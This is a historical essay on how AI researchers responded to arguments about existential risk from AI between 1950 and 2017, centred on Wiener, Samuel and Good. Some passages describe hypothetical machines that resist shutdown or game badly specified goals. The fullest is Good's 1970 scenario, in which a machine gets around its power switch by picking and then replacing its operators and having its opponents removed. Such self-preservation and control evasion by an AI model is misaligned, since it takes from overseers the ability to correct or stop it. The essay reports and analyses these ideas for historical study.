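# How AI Researchers Responded to Existential Risk Arguments Before 2017

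## What was being argued, and what counts as a response

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that machines more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Since about 1950, a few mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that this could happen. For decades, few of the people who built AI systems published responses. An early exception was Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program learned from its own games. He published a reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. By January 2017, researchers were signing open letters about the risk, disputing it in public and writing technical papers on it.

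The "singularity" is the popular name for a point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast to predict. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) wrote that the idea had received more debate outside mainstream AI than within it. He suggested that this was because many of its proponents came from outside the field and because it had become associated with life extension and transhumanism (the project of using technology to take people beyond their present limits).

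### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the phrase "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved the phrase for those that are global in scope and terminal in intensity, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify because humanity could recover, and a genocide does not qualify because it is local. The wording is slightly awkward for AI, since machines that replaced humanity might themselves count as intelligent life from Earth. The plainer sense, human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, avoids this problem.

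Bostrom also made the concept depend on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody involved could be certain beforehand. Under this definition, a researcher who thinks a machine catastrophe is unlikely has not denied that there is a risk.

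Human-level AI is, roughly, a machine that does about everything a person can do intellectually. Survey authors had to be more exact, and they chose different wordings. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll of 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term on purpose, because they expected "human-level intelligence" to put some respondents off. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the name for their 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and raised the bar: unaided machines had to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, had proposed an "employment test", which MIRI's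 *What is AGI?* (2013) lists beside a test in which a robot earns a university degree. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.)

The wording of the question matters a good deal. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents a logically similar question, about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks. The pooled forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this within 122 years, compared with 45 years for all tasks.

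The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defines it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from scientific creativity to social skills and general wisdom. The statistician I. J. Good had used "ultraintelligent machine" for nearly the same thing in 1965. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They outdo any individual at some tasks, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at other tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. He left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, so the common objection that machines cannot be conscious does not bear on whether they could be superintelligent in this sense.

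### The argument in four premises

Writers on AI risk put the case in many ways, but most versions rest on four claims:

1. Ability: machines will at some point exceed people across most or all intellectual work.
2. Speed: they may do so quickly, which would leave little time to react.
3. Goals: the goals of such machines will not be right by default.
4. Correction: once such a machine is running, people will find it hard to correct or switch off.

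*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the origins of these premises. The speed premise goes back to Good's "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a better successor. The goals premise rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The correction premise draws on computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals would tend to acquire the same "drives", including self-preservation and acquiring resources.

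The argument needs both the premise about goals and the premise about correction, because a machine with the wrong goal does limited harm if its operators can fix it, and a machine that nobody can stop is no threat if it pursues the right ends. The argument depends least on the premise about speed. Bostrom wrote in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would be pivotal whether it came abruptly or gradually. A fast transition mainly removes the chance to notice and repair a mistake.

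A researcher could reject any one of the four, such as the claim about ability, and keep the rest. In 2006 the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the field's founding workshop there, asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "never", according to figures Müller and Bostrom later published. Someone who voted that way could still think that a superhuman machine, if one ever existed, would improve itself fast, have the wrong goals and resist correction. The vote is imperfect evidence even about ability, because the question covered "every other aspect" of intelligence. A voter might have had emotion or consciousness in mind and still have expected machines to plan better than people do.

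Walsh's 2016 paper rejected only the claim about speed. He expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway improvement would follow. One of his reasons was diminishing returns. Suppose a machine's first redesign of itself adds half its original ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 2, so the machine can improve forever without getting beyond double its starting level. Whether returns would shrink like this is an empirical question, and the past AI systems Walsh cited are weak evidence about machines able to do AI research. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), matching each of Walsh's six arguments with one from his own earlier work. He considered much the same points as Walsh but weighed them differently. He conceded that a singularity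 might not happen, but leaned toward thinking that it would.

The goals premise is easier to misread. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, described the general problem as indifference rather than malevolence. A researcher who replies that machines have no reason to hate people has therefore not rejected the premise. Rejecting it would take something like the view that greater intelligence brings better goals, which Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, labels "Superintelligence is Benevolence". Someone who believed this could accept that machines will overtake humanity within a week and that nobody will be able to stop them, and still not be worried.

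The usual reply to the argument that a machine's goals would be hard to correct is that people can always turn the machine off. A researcher who gives this reply may well accept that the first version will have the wrong goals, since most software has faults at first, but expect the operators to fix them. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, because it achieves nothing once it is off. The reply therefore needs a supporting claim. One such claim, also on Yampolskiy's list, is that a machine would not try to preserve itself unless someone programmed it to.

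Another objection, to the argument as a whole, is that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of if-then steps, any one of which could fail. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society and is not an AI researcher, made this complaint in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes. That is true, but someone who gave each of the four premises an even chance, and treated them as independent, would still put the probability that all four are true at (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6 percent. The premises are probably not independent, and speed is not strictly necessary, so the figure could well be higher. A researcher can therefore have moderate doubts about every premise and still think the problem deserves work, but dismissing the risk altogether requires confidence that at least one premise is false.

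### Four kinds of response

Advocates of AI safety have already classified the replies. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described three kinds of "but": denying that the problem is real, accepting that it is real but saying we should not try to solve it, and proposing an oversimplified instant solution. Yampolskiy made a much longer list in six categories. Both men sorted the replies to rebut them. Yampolskiy also borrowed the vocabulary of climate-change denial, and the "scientific consensus" he refers to is that of the AI safety community itself. This framing assumes much of what the critics dispute. For a history, it is more useful to sort the replies by what each researcher did with the argument, which gives four categories.

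Some researchers rejected the argument, claiming that at least one premise is false. For example, a panel convened in 2009 by AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control.

Others granted the premises, or left them open, but said it was too early to act. This reply has two versions, and different evidence bears on each. The first is a forecast that superintelligence is centuries away, so effort spent on it now is wasted. Yampolskiy answers that safety mechanisms might take even longer to develop than the machines. The second is that nobody can do useful safety work before the systems exist, and a single useful result would count against this claim.

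Some researchers turned to nearer-term harms. After arguing against the idea of runaway AI, Walsh ended his paper by urging people to plan now for AI's effects on work and war. A statement like this may express a considered view about priorities or be a way of changing the subject, and readers often cannot tell which from the text alone.

Finally, some researchers responded by treating a piece of the argument as a technical problem, such as how to build a learning program that accepts correction. A person can doubt the speed premise completely and still want an off switch that works, so a paper on the subject is poor evidence of what its author thought about extinction.

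These categories describe statements rather than people, since a researcher could make more than one kind. Walsh both rejected and redirected in one short paper. The categories also leave out silence, which was very common and is hard to interpret. Müller and Bostrom wrote that in some quarters people ignored these issues or considered them science fiction, but a researcher who published nothing was not necessarily unworried. In about 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not report how many answered that question, so the split is only a rough indication.

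### Who counts as an AI researcher

Here, an AI researcher means someone who published in the field or led part of it. Samuel, Michie, Nilsson, Russell and Walsh qualify, but most of the people who made the case for risk do not. Wiener and Good were mathematicians, Bostrom is a philosopher, and Vernor Vinge, who popularised the singularity, was a computer scientist better known for his science fiction. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI, and he wrote from outside the universities. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, whose warnings drew wide attention from 2014 on, were also outsiders. Yampolskiy is a borderline case because he works in a computer science department and has published at AI conferences, but mostly as an advocate on this one subject.

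Survey results depend on who counts as an AI researcher. Müller and Bostrom had 170 respondents from four groups, but Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of them came from the list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Those 29 gave an average probability of 8 percent to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence, which the questionnaire described as existential catastrophe. People who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, most of whom also did technical work, gave 24 percent. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 352 responses. Their sample represents machine learning researchers well, but is less representative of those in robotics or planning.

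Yampolskiy objects to asking AI researchers about the risk at all. He argues that expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety, just as an expert on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He may be right about whose opinion should settle the question, but researchers' opinions are still the evidence for how the field received the argument.

### The state of the field, and three meetings at Asilomar

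Researchers' views of the argument depended partly on what their machines could do. For much of the period, the typical AI program ran on facts and rules that people had written by hand. An extreme case was CYC, a huge store of common-sense knowledge. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a team had been feeding it facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. Early promises of general intelligence within a few decades went unmet, and funding collapsed twice, in what the field calls AI winters. The first came in the 1970s, when the British government cut support after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and American military funders also pulled back. The second came in the late 1980s, when the market for rule-based "expert systems" failed. From 2012, faster hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks, a decades-old technique in which a program learns from examples.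 Within four years, these "deep learning" systems had made large gains in image recognition, matched human performance on most of a set of Atari video games, and beaten a champion at the board game Go. Burden et al. report that the computation used to train leading systems, which had doubled about every two years since 1960, began to double in less than six months.

In this history, "Asilomar" can refer to any of three meetings held at the conference centre of that name on the California coast. In 1975, biologists met there to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures met there in February 2009. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, organised a much larger conference there on beneficial AI.

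## Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply, 1950–1964

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people destroyed their machines because they feared the machines would come to rule them. The mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both cited Butler when they raised the same prospect for computers. Turing, who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, raised it in a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He gave the talk on The '51 Society, a BBC programme from Manchester on which a panel discussed each guest's talk.

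Turing proposed a machine that would learn from experience, with a person training it much as a teacher trains a child. Once machines could think, he said, they would probably soon overtake people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, as Samuel Butler had described.

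Turing's prediction was tentative and conditional, since he had asked his listeners to assume for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He gave no date, and he did not explain how the machines would take control or what they would do with it. Of the four premises, he asserted the one about ability, hinted at the one about speed, and did not address the ones about goals and correction. Just before the prediction, he had mentioned intellectuals who would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant either remark.

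### Wiener's article

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He made a much fuller argument than Turing's, first in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959 and then in its journal, *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected an opinion that he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also rejected the conclusion that many people drew from it and used to dismiss Butler, that a machine must always stay open to human interference.

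His first reason was that a machine may finish its task long before people understand what it is doing, even if they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. Their criticism then comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can brake. This argument requires only that machines be faster than people at the task, not cleverer. Speed here means how quickly a machine does its task, whereas the speed premise in later versions of the argument concerns how quickly machines improve.

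Wiener's evidence came from checkers. A learning program for the game scores each legal move on a few features of the resulting position and plays the move with the highest total. In *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface he signed in August 1963, Wiener illustrated the scoring with weights of 10 for command of the board, 3 for mobility and 2 for number of pieces. With these weights, a move that gains one unit of command scores 10, and a move that gains one unit of mobility and two pieces scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the program plays the first. Between games, the program reviews its record and calculates which weights fit the wins better than the losses. If the weights become 9, 4 and 4, the first move scores 9 and the second scores 4 + 8 = 12, so the program now plays the second. The programmer chose the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the new weights or the move that follows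 from them.

Wiener reported that a checkers program like this could, after 10 to 20 hours of play, beat the man who had written it. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The program's author could no longer predict its moves, but it still kept to the rules of checkers, pursued the goal he had given it, and stopped when he stopped it.

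The victory was also modest. Samuel, who wrote the program, said he was no expert at checkers, and Wiener acknowledged in his book that Samuel could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. The program's best-known success was a single win in 1962 against Robert Nealey. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people exaggerated that win over the years, and many wrongly came to believe that checkers was a solved game.

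Wiener then moved from checkers to nuclear war, where failing to predict a machine could be fatal. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them. The machine would have to learn from a war game, which needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine could find a policy that won "on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

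In Wiener's second example, which had lower stakes, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it fills his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. He goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he can no longer sense the position of his body, so he falls over. With a fast machine, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

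Wiener's argument is an early answer to the objection that people can always turn the machine off. Omohundro argued decades later that a machine would have a reason to keep itself running, but Wiener's machine does not resist. This makes his argument easier to accept, but it also makes the problem he describes easier to fix, because better monitoring would have saved the bottle maker. Monitoring would help less in a war that is over in minutes.

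Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help and also wants him to obey, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and he thought Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines came to operate at a higher level. The comparison is the weakest part of the article, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get its wishes. He also expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level of thinking, at least for a long time.

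On the last page, Wiener turned to stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The magic fulfills his wish literally, without the conditions he took for granted. Wiener expected the same trouble whenever people work with an agency essentially foreign to them and do not fully communicate what they want. If they also cannot step in once the machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Stuart Russell and other advocates of AI safety later quoted this passage often. It combines the premises about goals and correction by locating the danger in a machine that has the wrong purpose and that nobody can stop in time.

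Wiener offered no technical remedy in the article and did not call for a halt. He closed by observing that science unfolds so slowly that an individual scientist sees only a small part of the process. From this he concluded that scientists should not assume that rushing to use new powers is always for the best.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later, on 16 September 1960. In the central passage, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Wiener had attributed almost exactly this opinion to the man in the street, and his main evidence against it was Samuel's own program. Samuel wrote that the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary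 intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's account fits Wiener's bottle factory. The programmer intends maximum production, and the machine derives subsidiary intentions from that, such as ordering more glass or running through the night. It has no will, adds no purpose of its own and does not malfunction, but the owner still goes bankrupt. The war machine that wins on points also does what it was programmed to do. Both cases illustrate Wiener's main argument, because the machine carries out a badly specified purpose exactly as given, and Samuel's description of where its intentions come from explains how the failure happens.

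Samuel's reply is stronger against other parts of the article. The comparison with slavery only works if a machine has wishes apart from its orders, and Samuel was right that nothing in a checkers program suggested that. The same objection applies to one of the magic stories Wiener mentioned along with the monkey's paw, about the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who is determined to kill the fisherman who frees him. The genie is dangerous because he has a purpose of his own, which Samuel said a machine could not have, and not because he takes orders literally.

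A stronger version of Samuel's position is that if every subsidiary intention follows from rules the programmer wrote, he controls them all and only has to write the rules carefully. This holds when he can see what his rules imply. Wiener took up the point in *God and Golem, Inc.*, without attributing it. He agreed that "in one sense" the designer builds in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all of its new habits. Samuel would have had no trouble beating his own program if he had foreseen its new habits.

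Samuel told *Fortune* magazine in 1964 that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. If so, he might have understood the program completely and still lost. But this difference in speed was the basis of Wiener's first argument, that a person who needs years to check an analysis cannot correct a decision the machine makes in seconds.

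Neither man changed his position much afterwards, though Wiener changed his emphasis. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and an attempt to hand machines some problems that ought to be theirs. Wiener gave an interview in February 1964, a month before he died, which U.S. News & World Report published as *Machines Smarter Than Men?* He blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness" and the worship of gadgets. He thought robots taking over the earth would remain science fiction unless people chose to leave everything to the machine. Asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he answered, "If we let them." He still wanted the criterion for winning a war to be what people really want, and he proposed that military computers show the consequences of pushing the button and when not to push it, rather than when to push it.

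By this point Wiener thought the danger came from people, much as Samuel did, but they still disagreed about how easily people would avoid it. Robert Fano, who ran MIT's large computing effort, Project MAC, took a position between theirs. U.S. News & World Report asked him whether anyone should halt computer technology before it was too late. He replied that this was like trying to stop a river, and that the sensible course was to build dams and control the flow. He also compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. That comparison doesn't cover Wiener's example of the bottle maker, who was not irresponsible but did not know that anything was going wrong.

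### Armer and the more usual opponent

Most AI researchers of the time were arguing with people who thought that intelligent machines were impossible or that the very idea was offensive, not with people like Wiener. Paul Armer, who headed computing research at the RAND Corporation, wrote "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" for the first group. Readers mostly know the paper from the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, but a bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011) dates the RAND version to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply.

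Armer wanted to improve the climate of opinion around the research. He treated intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions, so a machine could be ahead of people on some and far behind on others. He also answered familiar objections, such as the claim that a machine can do only what its programmer tells it. Samuel used the same claim to reassure Wiener. Researchers defending the field therefore wanted to show sceptics that machines could be original, but to show Wiener that they could not. Both arguments can be sound if "original" means unforeseen in the first and self-willed in the second, but the difference was easy to miss in a public dispute.

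### How researchers divided in *Fortune*

In October 1964 *Fortune* published *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which compared several researchers' views. Burck listed three fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to reduce people to an inferior role, and that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. An earlier article in the magazine's series had covered unemployment, so he asked researchers in the field about the other two. He noted that many researchers disliked the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it aroused irrelevant emotional responses.

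Burck placed Samuel near the centre. Some of Samuel's forecasts were bold. He thought that within about twenty years businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. He also expected that programs would modify their own rules and that a machine might design and build a more powerful one, which is close to what Good called an intelligence explosion a year later. None of this troubled him, because he believed people would have to show the machine how to do each of these things. That would require a still greater understanding of their own, so they would necessarily stay in control.

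Samuel's own program is a counterexample. It improved its play using a way of learning that Samuel had to understand, but he did not have to understand checkers better than the program did for it to beat him. Staying ahead of machines in the theory of learning therefore does not guarantee staying ahead of them in what they learn.

Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that could act independently of people. Researchers were already building small devices along these lines, such as the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters by automatically strengthening some of its connections. But Samuel thought that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him by citing others' estimate that a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion,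 at 5 cents per brain cell and 1 cent per connection.

That figure does not follow from the article's own numbers, which are 10 billion brain cells with an average of 100 connections each, at $0.05 per cell and $0.01 per connection. The cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion, for a total of about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred million times less than the estimate. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the highest number in the article, the total would be about $1 trillion. Not knowing how to wire the cells together was a much better reason for doubt than the price. Samuel added that the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking better, and that their control would grow with their understanding. The neural networks of the 2010s are evidence against this, since they improved greatly with faster hardware and more training, without a comparable advance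 in the theory of thought.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology expected far more of machines. They believed that a program would eventually do practically everything a human brain can do. With J. C. Shaw they had written the Logic Theory Program, which found proofs for theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, at least one shorter than the original. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. With three years to go, he stood by this. Newell and Simon also held that a person is exactly as determinate as a computer, since genes and experience program him. These two leading researchers in Samuel's own field willingly held a belief that he had presented in 1960 as an absurdity his opponents would have to accept.

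Marvin Minsky of MIT was nearly as optimistic. He thought an era was beginning that would "quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines", and that computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. He thought a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, five with hard work, or forever "if we loaf". Burck did not report any worry about control from Minsky, Newell or Simon.

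The psychologist Ulric Neisser was among the most doubtful about machine intelligence, but he still worried about how computers would be used. He argued that human thought develops as a person grows, is bound up with emotion, and serves many motives at once, while a computer program is single-minded and "shallowly motivated". He thought that machines that really thought like people would be no more frightening than people are. He feared that governments and armies would use computers for decisions in which the right answer depends on many motives together, even though a computer could be relied on only in situations that its programmer had anticipated. This is close to the concern on Wiener's last page, without the argument about speed. Rejecting the premise about machines' ability did not remove the danger Neisser described, because it came from machines with too little intelligence for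 the work people gave them.

David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had made similar points in *Science*. They warned that a computer planning a highway on physical factors alone may choose an ugly route, and that a military system may react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to exercise judgment. They asked people to work out what they wanted from machines before relying on them. Burck found the warnings valid but one-sided, because they rested on supposition rather than experience. He added that military experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a company that handed its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors.

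The point about competition is a reasonable answer to the bottle factory example, because when one owner goes bankrupt, the others learn from it. It does not work for nuclear war, because there is no later round for a more careful competitor to win. The demand for experience fails there too because, as Wiener argued, by the time anyone had enough experience, there might be nobody left to use it.

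### Samuel's 1981 note

Samuel returned to the dispute at 79, when Pesi Masani, the mathematician editing Wiener's collected works, asked him to comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. He wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in later life and had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

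Samuel still cared about the quarrel in 1981. In the covering letter, dated 4 March, he told Masani that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review (Samuel, 1981). A draft in the same file accuses Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

His verdict was fair as a summary of the previous twenty years. Computers had done a great deal of good, and no learning machine had started a war. But Wiener's warning was about machines fast and capable enough to act before people could correct them, and few machines in 1981 had that authority. Samuel's note also weakened one of his own grounds for confidence. In 1952, Wiener had seen little danger because computers were far simpler than brains and had no independent will. Samuel now wrote that the gap in complexity had narrowed greatly, thanks to chips that would soon hold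 a million circuit elements, and that computers would take over many tasks Wiener had thought beyond them. The remaining reason for calm was that computers had no will, which Samuel called "still valid" in one draft, but the bottle factory had no will either.

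## Good's intelligence explosion and the founders of AI, 1959–1993

Samuel thought a machine might one day design a more powerful machine, but he expected people to stay in control because they would have to show it how. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Turing, started from the same possibility but concluded that machines would far surpass people. He developed the idea in papers published between 1959 and 1970.

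### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a research report for IBM, Good imagined a machine capable of designing a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. The outcome might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good stated both the speed premise and the goals premise in these few sentences, but did not explain there how to give a machine an aim.

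Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a route to such a machine. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby and only a million of those years to develop the human form. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but a small further increase in cost would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good also thought the saying that a computer does only what its programmer tells it, which Samuel had used against Wiener, was becoming less convincing. His example was a program that proved the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror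 image, a proof he considered better than any the programmers would have thought of.

The best-known version of Good's argument takes up about a page of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about how brains store and recall meaning. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

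The first two steps of Good's argument are close to true by definition, since a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task also outdoes them at designing machines. But a machine that can design a better machine may not be able to design a much better one, or to do so soon. The argument for an explosion therefore depends on a further claim about how fast the machines improve.

Good spent more effort on two other objections. The first came from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. The second came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does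 not want to lose its job. Good answered that a selfish machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

Good also suggested a value for an ultraintelligent machine. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good put the machine at a million times that, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant.

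### What the explosion needs

A small model, which is not Good's own, makes the missing claim explicit. Let *I* be a machine's ability at designing machines, and suppose that each machine works on its successor. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*p*, starting from *I* = 1.

The exponent *p* sets how much faster improvement becomes as the designer improves. Doubling *I* multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^*p*. The value of *p* depends on two opposing effects. More capable designers find improvements faster, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find.

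| *p* | Ability at time *t* | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | e^*t* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With *p* = 0.5, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. With *p* = 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, like money earning compound interest. With *p* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to 1, so ability becomes infinite at *t* = 1. No real machine can do that, so the model must stop applying at some earlier point, where something else, such as the supply of energy or the time needed to build hardware, limits growth.

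Good's word "explosion" fits *p* = 2 well and *p* = 0.5 badly. His other conclusion, that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, requires much slower growth, since even with *p* = 0.5 ability reaches 100 times its starting value at *t* = 18. The model does not specify how long a unit of time is. With *p* = 2, people would have a month to react if one unit is a month, and several generations if it is a century. Ability also grows without limit for every value of *p*, so the model cannot represent Walsh's example of a machine that improves forever without doubling its ability.

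The dispute over the intelligence explosion is therefore mainly about *p*, and Good gave no evidence on it. His guess about doubling the cost concerns only the first step beyond human level, not whether later steps get easier or harder. An editor's note printed after his 1962 essay raised the opposite possibility, that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but machine design could also turn out to be like this.

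The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to Good's idea in lectures in 1949, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about the subject. He proposed that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while each machine above that level can build a more complex one, so the process can become explosive. His claim is about when improvement can start, and it also leaves *p* open.

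### Docility and the power switch

Good's condition of docility assumes part of what it is supposed to secure. A machine that willingly tells people how to control it is already cooperating with them. Good had more to say about what might happen otherwise in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, he described how a machine could get around this:

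1. It recommends who should operate it, and suggests paying them well.
2. It selects older men who are not worried about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces these operators with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

The first two steps would not look like an attack, because the machine gives advice that benefits the operators and they take it. Wiener had worried that people would not know when to turn a machine off. Good's machine gives the people who could turn it off no reason to do so, and then removes them. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. His example shows that a switch does not guarantee control, but it assumes a machine that already wants to stay on and understands office politics very well. Good did not explain where that wish would come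 from, which Omohundro later tried to do.

Good also considered a future in which people became extinct and the machines carried on. If machines could not be conscious, this would be a "zombie world", interesting in its workings but pointless. He gave it a value of zero, and thought it preferable to societies where most people lived in misery, which he gave a negative value.

Good wanted researchers to start work without waiting for better forecasts. He argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be so great that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards, and he called for an association to consider the matter, but nothing came of the proposal.

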